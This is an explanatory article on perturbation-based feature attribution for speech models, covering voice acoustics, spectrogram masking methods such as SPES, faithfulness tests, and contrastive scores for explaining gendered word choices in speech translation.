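# Perturbation-based feature attribution for speech models

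## Speech signals, speech models and causal evidence

Perturbation-based feature attribution is a set of methods for finding out which parts or properties of a recording a speech model uses. Researchers change the audio, for instance by silencing a stretch of it or raising the speaker's pitch, and measure how the model's output changes. They need such methods because a model may respond to what a person says, how they say it, or who is speaking.

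When "I have become a student" is translated from English into Italian, the verb has to agree with the speaker's gender, "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. The English words don't indicate which is right, so a system that translates written text can only guess. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) note in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that such systems typically fall back on the masculine form or on a stereotype. A system that translates speech also receives the speaker's voice. This is only a hint, since some women have low voices and a person's gender is not an acoustic fact, but a model could learn from its training data to use it. Finding out whether a model does so, and which aspect of the voice it uses, first requires knowing what a voice consists of.

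### Source and filter

Phoneticians describe speech as a sound source followed by a filter. In a vowel, the source is the vocal folds in the larynx, which vibrate as air from the lungs passes between them and let through a puff of air each time they open. The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, which amplifies some frequencies and damps others depending on the position of the tongue, jaw and lips. Consonants such as [s] have a different source, the turbulence of air forced through a narrow gap, and [z] combines this turbulence with vocal fold vibration.

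*Voice Acoustics*, an introduction from the University of New South Wales, demonstrates the source-filter account with 3D-printed vocal tracts in the positions for "had" and "heard". When a synthetic laryngeal airflow was fed into these tracts, the sound measured at the "lips" had peaks roughly at the frequencies that each tract, measured separately, amplified most. The introduction also warns that the separation is incomplete, because source and filter affect each other to some degree.

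The rate at which the vocal folds vibrate is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. In speech, F0 is usually between 100 and 400 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). The vibration also contains harmonics, which are components at whole-number multiples of F0. For example, folds vibrating at 115 Hz also produce energy at 230, 345 and 460 Hz, and at higher multiples.

The filter then strengthens the harmonics that lie near a resonance of the vocal tract. These resonances, and the peaks they produce in the sound's spectrum, are called formants and are numbered from the lowest frequency up as F1, F2 and so on. The first two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which the vowel of "tea" has an F1 of 268 Hz and an F2 of 2,416 Hz, while the vowel of "moo" has almost the same F1, 295 Hz,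 but an F2 of only 817 Hz.

Formants also depend on the speaker. If the vocal tract is modelled as a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, its lowest resonance is c/(4L), where c is the speed of sound (about 340 metres per second) and L is the length of the tube. This gives 500 Hz for a 17-centimetre tube and about 567 Hz for a 15-centimetre one. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* explains that men have, on average, longer and thicker vocal folds and longer vocal tracts than women. Their F0 and formants therefore both tend to be lower. Because these two cues usually occur together, despite having separate physical causes, it is hard to tell from ordinary recordings which one a listener or a model relies on.

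Intensity is the energy of the sound, heard as loudness. Timing covers the length of sounds, the pauses and the speaking rate. Intensity, timing and the movement of F0 together make up prosody, which can turn a statement into a question without changing a word. Voice quality depends on how the vocal folds move. In a breathy voice they never close completely, and the high harmonics are weak. In a creaky voice they are so slack that successive cycles differ in length and the pitch is unclear.

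### Pitch information above the fundamental

Most of the voiced signal carries information about pitch, including frequencies well above F0. Neighbouring harmonics lie exactly F0 apart, so the distance between any two neighbours gives the pitch, even when the component at F0 itself is missing.

Landline telephones carry roughly 300 to 4,000 Hz, which removes the first two components of a 115 Hz voice. The harmonics at 345, 460 and 575 Hz still get through, 115 Hz apart, so the listener hears the right pitch. According to UNSW, human pitch perception relies mostly on harmonics at several hundred hertz, even when the lower ones are present. A change in pitch also moves higher harmonics by more hertz. If the speaker raises F0 by a tenth, the fundamental moves by 11.5 Hz and the tenth harmonic by 115 Hz.

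Artificial networks can use this information too. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to estimate F0 from simulated auditory nerve responses. They then tested the ten best networks on synthetic tones, filtering out the lower harmonics step by step. The networks discriminated pitch well as long as the fifth harmonic or a lower one remained. For a 200 Hz voice, the fifth harmonic lies at 1,000 Hz, well inside the formant range. These networks were trained only to estimate pitch, so the experiment shows that the information is available in that range, but not whether a translation model uses it.

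### What the models receive and produce

A computer stores sound as a waveform, a list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 for each second of speech. Some models, such as wav2vec, take the waveform directly, while others, including OpenAI's Whisper, take a spectrogram. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and computes how much energy each window has at each frequency. Side by side, the windows form an image with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and darker shades for more energy. Formants appear as dark bands.

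A mel spectrogram adjusts the frequency axis to human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. A frequency f in hertz corresponds to 1127 ln(1 + f/700) mels. Filters spaced evenly in mels, commonly 80 or 128, collect the energy, and a logarithm compresses the result. With 80 filters, three seconds of speech become a grid of about 300 time steps by 80 channels, or about 24,000 cells. If the filters cover 0 to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring ones are about 28 Hz apart near 200 Hz and about 115 Hz apart near 3,000 Hz, so the harmonics of a deep voice stay distinct at low frequencies but merge at higher ones.

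The choice of input limits what an explanation can show. *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) points out that explanations of speech recognition based on raw waveforms have covered only the time dimension. These explanations can show when something important happened in the recording but not at which frequency.

Three kinds of model appear in this literature. A speech classifier assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of categories, such as emotions, and gives a probability for each category.

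A speech-to-text model transcribes or translates speech. Its encoder turns the audio into a sequence of internal vectors, and its decoder writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the tokens it has already written. Whisper has this design, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes in detail. The dependence on earlier tokens complicates attribution, because once the decoder has written one feminine form, it may write a second based on the text alone.

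An audio language model is a large language model that receives speech through an audio encoder and answers in text or speech. According to *Whisper ASR*, a guide by the software company ZeroEntropy, models such as Qwen2-Audio sometimes use the encoder of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, without its decoder. Findings about speech-to-text models do not automatically apply to audio language models that reuse their parts. Conti and colleagues, who studied encoder-decoder translation models, leave open whether audio language models process the voice in the same way.

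### Two ways of assigning scores

Feature attribution assigns each part or property of an input a score for its contribution to a model's output. When the parts are regions of a spectrogram, the scores form a saliency map, a picture of the spectrogram showing each region's score. A speech-to-text model can have a separate map for each output token, as in *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025), which applies feature attribution to speech recognition.

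Gradient-based methods score each cell of the input by computing how much the output would change if that cell changed very slightly. They are fast because they need only one or a few backward passes through the network to score all cells, but Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) note in *SPES* that gradients can be unstable and sensitive to noise. Perturbation-based methods change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They work with any architecture but are slow, since one map can take a great many runs. The two approaches can agree broadly and differ in detail. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) compared four methods on recordings of machines, and all four put most weight on low to middle frequencies. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, gave the finest patterns. The method that masked block by block often scored the areas directly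 above and below an important one as unimportant, which was an artifact of the blocks.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher plays a thousand recordings to a translation model and finds that it outputs "diventata" more often when F0 is high. This correlation does not show that the model uses F0. In natural recordings, a high F0 usually comes with high formants, so a model that used only the formants would produce the same correlation. A model that used no acoustic cue would also produce it if the women and men in the sample happened to talk about different things.

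Research on human listeners has the same difficulty. In the studies reviewed in *Voice gender diversity*, F0 was the strongest predictor of the gender that listeners perceived, and also the feature that researchers had examined most often. The ranking of features changed with the speech material. Formants mattered most in a study with synthetic, gender-ambiguous voices, and F2 became a key predictor in whispered speech, which has no F0.

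A speech model can carry information about the speaker through all its layers without using it, so examining its internal states is not enough by itself to show what affects its output. Several studies have found information about gender in these states, for example with probes (small classifiers that read a property from them). Conti and colleagues object that this work typically fails to connect the information to the output.

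Intervening on the input separates cues that normally occur together. The researcher takes a recording x, makes a copy x′ that differs in one respect, and compares the probabilities of the same output y, p(y | x) and p(y | x′). The speaker, sentence and microphone are the same in both recordings, so they can't explain a difference in probability. For the Italian verb, the researcher measures how probable the form the model gave (the target) is relative to the form it might have given (the foil). *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) scores such cases this way.

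Hearing experiments offer a model for this kind of design. *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children* used four Dutch words spoken by one woman. Researchers combined three mean F0 values (the original 201 Hz, 142 Hz and 100 Hz) with three apparent vocal-tract lengths (the original 13.5 cm, 15.1 cm and 16.6 cm), giving nine voices for each word. Some combinations, such as a 100 Hz voice with a 13.5 cm tract, would be rare in any natural sample, and these separate pitch from formants. The researchers also passed the unaltered version through the same software, so that listeners would not mistake a processing side effect for a difference in voice.

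The main weakness of interventions is their side effects, because an experiment tests the whole change and not only the intended part. Masking, for example, replaces part of the audio or spectrogram with a supposedly neutral value. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested three replacement values on three audio classifiers and 1,100 clips, and found that none was acoustically neutral when it covered the whole spectrogram. Zeros activated the category for silence, and random noise activated the one for broadband noise. The apparent effect of removing a sound can therefore come partly from whatever replaced it.

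### Regions and properties

Masking is used to find which regions of a recording, in time and frequency, mattered to a model's prediction. Controlled manipulation tests whether a property of the voice mattered by re-creating the recording with that one property changed and the words kept the same. Fucci and colleagues cite an example of each in their discussion of speech features. Becker and colleagues scored regions of the spectrogram for a classifier of speaker gender and found high scores at low frequencies. Pastor and colleagues changed pitch, speaking rate and background noise to see whether a model's prediction depended on them.

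A frequency band is not itself an acoustic property, but Conti and colleagues treat 80 to 350 Hz as the pitch range and 350 to 2,500 Hz as the formant range. The scores in their translation models were highest in the upper band, with two peaks near F1 and F2. They conclude that formants matter more than pitch, though they do not exclude a role for pitch.

A high score for a frequency band does not by itself show which property of speech the model uses. A 115 Hz voice has eighteen harmonics between 350 and 2,500 Hz, and their spacing gives the pitch. The formants amplify the harmonics closest to them, so evidence about pitch is strong in the same places as evidence about the vocal tract. High scores there would be consistent with a model that uses formants, harmonic spacing, or both. The lower band also contains more than pitch, since the F1 of "tea" (268 Hz) and the F1 of "moo" (295 Hz) both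 fall inside it. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing F0 while holding the formants fixed, then changing the formants while holding F0 fixed.

Controlled manipulation has a different limitation. If raising F0 throughout the sentence changes "diventato" to "diventata", the researcher has good evidence that pitch affects the model's output, but does not know where in the sentence it has that effect. The model could have used the voice during "I", during "become", or across the whole recording. Masking one word at a time can narrow that down.

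## Masking parts of the spectrogram

To find out which regions of a recording a model used, a researcher has to decide how large the masked regions should be, what to put in their place and how to measure the change in the output. Early methods differ from current ones on all three points.

### Bubble noise, mask estimators and LIME

One early method covered speech with noise instead of removing it. Mandel (2016), in *Directly Comparing the Listening Strategies of Humans and Machines*, mixed sentences with "bubble" noise, which is loud noise with randomly placed gaps that let small parts of the speech through. The experimenter makes many mixtures of one sentence, each with gaps in different places, and records whether a listener, either a person or a speech recognizer, identifies the sentence. A particular time and frequency counts as important if the listener tends to identify the sentence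 when the noise has a gap there.

Trinh and Mandel extended the comparison to neural recognizers in a 2021 paper with the same title. The gaps in their noise were up to 350 milliseconds wide. For each point in the spectrogram, they correlated audibility (from 0 for full noise to 1 for none) with correct recognition across the mixtures, and kept the points where the correlation was significant at the 0.01 level. People recognized "two" partly from the burst of noise at the start of the word. For "zero", people used energy below 1,000 Hz, while an older statistical recognizer depended on a region between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz that contained little speech energy. The maps of significant points for a neural recognizer were closer to the human ones.

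The maps also depended on the task. Listeners chose between eight sentences, and only one contained "green". Anyone who recognized that word knew the rest of the sentence, so the maps for that sentence's other words also highlighted "green".

Mapping one sentence with bubble noise takes hundreds of mixtures. *Bubble Cooperative Networks for identifying important speech cues* (Trinh, McFee and Mandel) replaced the repeated trials with a mask estimator, a second network that learns to add as much noise as possible while the recognizer still gives the right answer. The places it leaves clean are the important ones. On short nonsense words, it covered 97.7% of the spectrogram with noise, and the recognizer's accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%. *Identifying Important Time-frequency Locations in Continuous Speech Utterances* (Kavaki and Mandel) did the same for continuous speech. Its estimator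 covered 90.5% of the spectrogram, and the share of wrong characters rose from 11.1% to 13.9%.

That estimator left no clean regions above about 1,700 Hz for fricatives such as [s], although [s] has most of its energy above 4,000 Hz. A mask of this kind shows which regions are enough for the recognizer to succeed, but the recognizer may also use other regions when they are available.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) came to speech from image classification. In *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) cut the waveform into pieces of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds each, and set a random 5% of the pieces to zero. They made 100 of these copies for each recording and transcribed them all. Because LIME needs a categorical output, they labelled each new transcript correct or incorrect according to its similarity to the original transcript.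 LIME then fits a linear model that predicts a copy's label from the pieces left in it, and the weight of each piece is its score. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) describes this scoring for single speech sounds.

The size of the explanations depended heavily on the definition of a "correct" transcript. When any changed word made a transcript incorrect, explanations from one of the three methods Wu and colleagues tested included 92% of the recording on average. Explanations were smaller under a looser rule based on similarity of meaning.

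### How SPES makes a saliency map

Fucci and colleagues introduced SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-Text Generation) in 2024, designing it for models that generate one token at a time. It masks small patches of the spectrogram and measures the effect on every output token.

SPES first divides the spectrogram into patches using SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring cells with similar energy. The borders of the patches therefore tend to follow structures such as formants. SPES runs SLIC three times, to get 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. One second of an 80-channel spectrogram has about 8,000 cells, so the patches average 13 to 20 cells, depending on the run. The three sets of patches have different borders, so SPES sometimes masks two neighbouring cells together and sometimes separately.

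Once a recording exceeds 7.5 seconds for speech recognition, or 5 seconds for translation, the number of patches stops growing and the patches get larger instead. Without this cap, the possible combinations of patches multiplied while the number of masks stayed the same, and the maps for long recordings got worse.

SPES then creates a random mask M, a grid with a 0 for every cell it hides and a 1 for every cell it keeps. Each patch has a 50% chance of being hidden. Multiplying the spectrogram by M sets the hidden cells to 0. Because the software has already normalized the spectrogram by subtracting the recording's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, 0 stands for average energy and silence would be a negative number. Masking therefore lowers the energy of a loud vowel but raises the energy of a pause. Setting samples of a waveform to zero, as Wu and colleagues did, inserts actual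 silence.

Fucci and colleagues chose the average because their models were trained on spectrograms masked with that value. Developers often train speech models with SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram with the average to make the model more robust. SPES only partly matches this training because it blanks hundreds of small patches at once, whereas SpecAugment blanks a few continuous bands of time or frequency.

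The next step is to measure the effect of the mask. For each output token, SPES compares the decoder's probabilities p for the intact recording with its probabilities q for the masked one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

r = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every entry v in the vocabulary, which has 8,000 entries for English. The value of r is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they differ more. Tracking only the probability of the chosen token would miss some changes. For example, if masking changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the top token's probability is unchanged, but r is about 0.22.

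The KL divergence does not indicate the direction of a change. A high value for "diventata" could mean that the masked region had made the word more or less likely, and the value does not show whether "diventato" became more likely. Scores that compare a target with a foil address this problem.

Finally, SPES repeats the procedure with N different masks and computes a score S for each cell:

S = Σ r_i (1 − M_i) / Σ (1 − M_i)

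Here r_i is the divergence under mask i, and 1 − M_i equals 1 if mask i hides the cell and 0 if it does not. The score is therefore the average divergence over all the masks that hide the cell. A small invented example has three patches and four masks:

| Mask | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Divergence r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
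| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Masks 1 and 2 hide A, so its score is (2.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.8. Masks 1, 3 and 4 hide B, which gives (2.0 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.93. Masks 2 and 3 hide C, which gives (1.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.1.

Patch A matters most. The score for B is misleading, because hiding B alone changed the output by only 0.2, and most of its 0.93 comes from mask 1, which also hid A. With thousands of masks, about half of those that hide B also hide A, and the same is true of C, so A adds a similar amount to both scores.

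### What the scores average over, and what they cost

Every run that contributes to a patch's score also lacks about half of the other patches, so even with unlimited masks, the score would not measure the effect of removing that patch from intact speech.

This matters when speech contains the same information in several places. Suppose two patches carry the same cue, and the output changes (r = 1) only if both are missing. Removing only one of them from the intact recording has no effect. SPES gives each a score of 0.5, because half the masks that hide one also hide the other. An irrelevant patch scores 0.25, because a quarter of the masks that hide it also hide both cue patches. So SPES finds a cue that removing one patch at a time would miss, but it could underrate a cue that the model uses in clear speech but not when half the spectrogram is missing.

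Fucci and colleagues tried hiding 30%, 50% and 70% of the patches on development data, and 50% gave the most faithful maps. They suggest that the model still performs too well when fewer patches are hidden and loses too much information when more are hidden.

SPES takes a lot of computation because it uses 20,000 masks for each recording, compared with 1,000 mixtures in some bubble-noise experiments and 100 copies in the LIME experiments. At a 50% rate, about 10,000 of the masks hide any given patch, so the random error in the patch's average divergence is about a hundredth of the standard deviation of the divergences. Later work kept the same number of masks, so *Echoes of Phonetics* would have needed about 44 million masked spectrograms for its 2,191 correctly transcribed sentences alone. Computation time also grows roughly with the square of the recording's length.

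### Holding the earlier words fixed

Because each token also depends on the ones before it, SPES makes a second map for the earlier text. It leaves the audio intact and gives each earlier token a 40% chance of having its vector replaced with zeros. It does this 2,000 times and averages the divergences in the same way.

When SPES masks the audio, it keeps the earlier tokens that the model generated from the intact recording. Suppose a model translates "I have become a student" as "Sono diventata una studentessa", where both the verb and the noun are feminine. When SPES explains "studentessa", the decoder still receives "diventata", even if the masked audio would have made the model generate "diventato". The map therefore shows only the direct effect of the audio on the noun, given that verb.

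Wu and colleagues instead let the model generate the whole sentence afresh from each masked recording. The voice can then also affect the noun indirectly, by changing the verb first. This is closer to what a user would get from a damaged recording, but the new sentence may differ in length and wording, so it is often unclear which new token corresponds to the old one. Fixing the earlier text avoids this problem, but a low audio score for "studentessa" would not show that the voice was irrelevant to it, since the voice could have affected the noun through "diventata".

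Before displaying the scores, SPES standardizes each map separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then rescales the audio and text maps for each token together to fit between 0 and 1. Fucci and colleagues treat the result as showing the relative importance of the audio and the earlier text. That interpretation needs caution because standardizing removes the overall size of the divergences. A token could have a higher maximum in the audio map because a few cells stand out, even if masking the text changed the output more.

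### Tests of faithfulness and compactness

If a map is faithful, removing the regions it ranks highest should harm recognition the most. Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, tested this on maps of single words in 100 sentences. Covering the important regions for a word with noise should prevent the recognizer from identifying that word but not the others, and covering everything else should have the opposite effect. When they covered the least important 89% of the speech energy, the recognizer still identified 29% of the target words with bubble-noise maps, which were made from 1,000 noisy mixtures, and 22% with maps that marked the loudest parts of each word. The bubble-noise maps were therefore slightly better than a loudness measure.

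Fucci and colleagues adapted this deletion test to whole sentences because an early mistake can change later words. They averaged the token maps into one map per sentence, set the top 5% of cells to 0, then the top 10% and so on, and regenerated the output each time. They plotted output quality against the share of deleted cells and took the area under the curve as the deletion score.

For English speech recognition, they measured quality by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Errors rise quickly when a map is faithful, so a high score is good. For translation into German and Spanish, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and here a low score is good. They measured compactness by the share of cells whose score exceeds a threshold, summarized over thresholds from 0 to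 1, with a smaller share meaning a more compact map.

All three models combined a Transformer decoder with a Conformer encoder, a common design for speech that mixes attention with convolution. The comparison included maps made by masking single cells and an improved version of bubble noise. It also included versions of SPES with one component changed:

| Method | English deletion (higher is better) | German deletion (lower is better) | Spanish deletion (lower is better) | English size | German size | Spanish size |
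|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 | 47.85 | 48.53 | 46.00 |
| Bubble noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 | 36.92 | 43.89 | 43.04 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 29.71 | 29.28 | 29.47 |
| SPES, one patch scale | 92.22 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 29.94 | 29.62 | 29.78 |
| SPES, regular grid | 90.73 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 33.31 | 33.09 | 32.90 |
| SPES, token probability instead of KL | 87.44 | 4.76 | 4.99 | 29.85 | 30.98 | 30.74 |

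Replacing the KL divergence with the change in the token's own probability harmed the deletion scores most. Patches that follow the energy in the spectrogram produced more compact maps than a regular grid, and using three scales instead of one made little difference. Masking single cells worked poorly, probably because the model can recover an isolated cell from its neighbours. In a separate check on development data, hiding audio and earlier text in the same runs lowered the English deletion score from about 94 to an average of 72.

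The large gap between SPES and bubble noise arises partly because SPES used 20,000 masks and bubble noise used 1,000. With 1,000 masks each, SPES scored 75.2 for English and bubble noise 65.0. Using much coarser patches, only 20 to 60 per second, raised the SPES score to 79.7. Small patches therefore help only when there are enough masks to distinguish them.

The test also favours SPES because it deletes cells by setting them to 0, as SPES does when it makes a map, whereas the bubble-noise maps come from adding noise. Because the test uses one averaged map per sentence, it gives only indirect evidence that the map for a particular word is right.

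### Do the maps look plausible?

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, which does not guarantee that it is faithful. Fucci and colleagues first checked plausibility along the time axis. They used separate software to find the interval in which the speaker said each word, and the average score was significantly higher inside that interval than outside it.

They then compared the words "so" and "no", which occurred 143 and 46 times. Both had high scores around 500 and 1,200 Hz, as expected for the vowel they share. "So" also had high scores above 4,000 Hz, where [s] has its energy, and "no" had a peak near 300 Hz, where [n] has its energy. The scores for "so" were at slightly higher frequencies when the speaker was a woman.

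The important cells were scattered across the spectrogram for some tokens, mostly punctuation marks but also the token that ends a sentence and the word "years", which often follows a number. The model needs little support from the audio to predict these tokens, and it probably used earlier text instead. In the maps of earlier text, a closing bracket often had its highest score on the opening bracket, a question mark on "what", and the German "zu" on "um", which introduces the same construction. In general, the token immediately before the explained one had the highest scores.

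### Vowels, fricatives and plosives

*Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) extended this kind of check from two words to most of the vowels and many of the consonants of English. It used a Conformer-based recognizer and TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which experts have marked where each speech sound begins and ends. Seven speakers read each of 450 sentences. The analysis kept the sentences that the model transcribed without error, applied SPES to them, and retained the top 3% of cells in each map.

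One measure was time coverage, the share of a sound's duration in which at least one frequency was among the top cells. Another was spectral match, how often a formant, or a consonant's strongest frequency, coincided with a top cell.

Vowels had time coverage close to 100%. Their spectral match was much higher for the first two formants than for the next two:

| Formant | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
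| F1 | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| F2 | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| F3 | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| F4 | 28.9% | 29.1% |

If the top 3% of cells in a three-second sentence all fell inside a 0.3-second word and were spread evenly over the frequencies, they would fill 30% of the word, which gives a baseline for these percentages. The match for F4 is about equal to this baseline, and the matches for F1 and F2 are more than twice as high. This supports the conclusion that the regions around F1 and F2 matter most for recognizing vowels.

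The match varied widely between vowels. For men, the F1 match was 96.5% for the vowel of "had" but only 42.7% for the vowel of "tea". Vowels like that of "tea" have a low F1, close to the fundamental frequency (F0). *Echoes of Phonetics* suggests that the peak in the saliency map may shift towards F0 in some of these vowels and be weaker in others, but does not determine the cause. The F1 match was lower for women than for men in every vowel.

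Among fricatives, the match was highest for the sibilants, which have a concentrated, hissing sound. The match was 76.4% for men and 75.1% for women in the "sh" of "ship", 48.5% and 54.5% in [s], and only 20.3% and 8.4% in [f]. The sibilants also had higher time coverage than most other fricatives.

A plosive such as [t] consists of a closure, when the speaker blocks the air, and a release, when the air bursts out. The model depended more on the release, where median time coverage was 100%, than on the closure, which is often silent. At the start of the release, the spectral match for [t] was 72.5% for men and 78.7% for women, while the match for [p] was about 22% for both sexes.

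The model may still use [f] and [p] despite their low figures, because spectral match checks only the single strongest frequency. The noise of [f] has a fairly flat spectrum, so its strongest frequency is largely random, and a model could use the overall shape of the noise without that frequency being especially important. For [p], the most important cells clustered below 1,000 Hz, though they seldom included the strongest frequency of the burst.

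## Scoring why the model chose one word over another

A TED speaker says "I was curious about that, too", and a translation model translates "curious" into Italian as "curiosa", the feminine form. An ordinary saliency map for "curiosa" highlights every region of the spectrogram that contributed to the word. Some regions may matter because they contain the sounds of "curious", which the model needs to produce the adjective in either gender. Others may matter because something in the voice led the model to choose "-a" over "-o". Each region has only one score, so the map can't separate the evidence for the word from the evidence for its gender.

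A contrastive explanation compares the target with a foil, in this case "curioso". Both forms mean "curious", so a region that only conveys this meaning should support them about equally, and its effects should cancel out. *The Unheard Alternative* was the first to apply contrastive explanations to speech-to-text models.

### The choice of foil

The idea comes from philosophers' work on explanation, where they argue that "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with a character who drank water because he was thirsty. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. Hating tea would explain that choice.

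In translation too, the foil determines what an explanation is about. An explanation of "curiosa" is about gender if the foil is "curioso", but would be about meaning if the foil were "interessata", the feminine form of "interested". The evidence for gender would then cancel out. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* that people tend to assume a foil even when an explanation doesn't name one, and that they may assume the wrong one.

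Language models make the problem worse because they choose from tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice involves both grammar and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". The word "dog" matters more for explaining why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and "stop" matters more for explaining why it chose "barking" over "walking".

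Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on sentences in which a known word determines the correct form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Overall, contrastive explanations gave more weight to the decisive word than ordinary ones did, and ordinary ones did not always do better than random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the decisive word was further from the predicted one. This is encouraging for speech translation, where the speaker's voice is audible throughout the sentence and the evidence for gender may not be in the word with the gendered ending.

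### Base, difference and relative scores

*The Unheard Alternative* makes its masks in the same way as SPES but replaces the KL divergence with a score based on the two words. Let p(t) and p(f) be the probabilities of the target and the foil for the intact recording, and p′(t) and p′(f) their probabilities after masking. The paper compares three scores:

Base score = p(t) − p′(t)

Difference score = (p(t) − p′(t)) − (p(f) − p′(f))

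Relative score = p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p′(t) / (p′(t) + p′(f))

The base score does not include the foil, so it gives a non-contrastive map. The difference score, from Yin and Neubig, is high when masking makes the target less likely and the foil more likely. The relative score comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who used it to measure how an intervention affects a text classifier. It measures how much masking reduces the target's share of the two words' combined probability. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the masked region had increased the foil's share.

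Suppose the model strongly prefers "curiosa", with p(t) = 0.9 and p(f) = 0.001. The table shows the effect of masking three invented patches:

| Patch | p′(t) | p′(f) | Base | Difference | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.00033 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.599 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.75 |

Masking patch A cuts the probabilities of both forms to about a third of their original values. The feminine form is still about 900 times as likely as the masculine, so A carries evidence for "curious" but none for gender. Masking patch B makes the feminine form only twice as likely, so B carries evidence for gender. The difference score is the same for both patches, while the relative score is about 0 for A and 0.33 for B.

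The difference score fails here because the foil's initial probability, p(f), is so low. Masking can lower it by at most 0.001, so the difference score is almost equal to the base score unless the foil becomes much more likely. Translation models often prefer one word this strongly.

Using raw probabilities causes part of this problem. Yin and Neubig write their formula for the model's output in general and mention the logit as one option. A logit is the number a model computes for each token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On this scale, masking A changes the model's preference by about 0.01 and masking B changes it by 6.1, so a difference score based on logits would easily distinguish them. *The Unheard Alternative* tested the difference score only on probabilities,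 so its results do not count against a version based on logits.

Even with logits, contrastive explanations can resemble ordinary ones. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for models that assign short biographies to one of five medical occupations. The rank correlation between them was 0.88 to 0.93 for the classifier RoBERTa, depending on its size, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates its answer as text. The explanations were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer, particularly for RoBERTa.

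Eberle and colleagues also tested the common claim that contrastive explanations are closer to human ones. People marked four words on average when explaining why someone was, say, a nurse rather than a physician, and eight when there was no foil. But the models' contrastive explanations agreed with the human ones no better than their ordinary explanations did. The case for using a foil in speech translation therefore depends on whether it isolates the choice of gender, not on whether it resembles human reasoning.

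### When the relative score misleads

Patch C in the table shows the main weakness of the relative score. Masking C makes both words extremely unlikely, so the model would write something else. The foil's probability falls to about a thirtieth of its original value. Yet C scores 0.75, more than twice as much as B, because the foil is now three times as likely as the other word.

Jacovi and colleagues deliberately ignored all outputs except the two they wanted to compare. This is less risky for a classifier with three or five categories, where those two often hold much of the probability. A translation model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. SPES also hides about half the patches in every run, so both words may often be unlikely.

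Averaging over thousands of masks should remove much of the random variation in such cases, but it would not help if damaged audio consistently shifted the model's output towards the masculine form. A region essential for recognizing "curious" could then get a high relative score for "curiosa" without containing any evidence of gender.

The relative score can also understate an effect. If masking a region reduces the preference for the target from 900:1 to 90:1, the score is only 0.01, although the preference is ten times weaker. The score is sensitive mainly to changes that bring the two words close together in probability or reverse their order. This makes it suitable for explaining why the model chose one form over the other, but a low score does not show that a region had no influence on the model's confidence.

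### From subwords to words

Computing the scores requires the probability of a whole word, but a speech-to-text model gives probabilities for tokens, which may be only parts of words. The chain rule combines them by multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The result can be wrong when one word is the beginning of another.

*The Unheard Alternative* gives an example in which the model translated "student" as the feminine "studentessa", written as two tokens, "studente" and "ssa". Their probabilities multiplied to 0.899. The masculine form, the single token "studente", had a probability of 0.908. The chain rule therefore gives the masculine form a higher probability, even though the model produced the feminine one.

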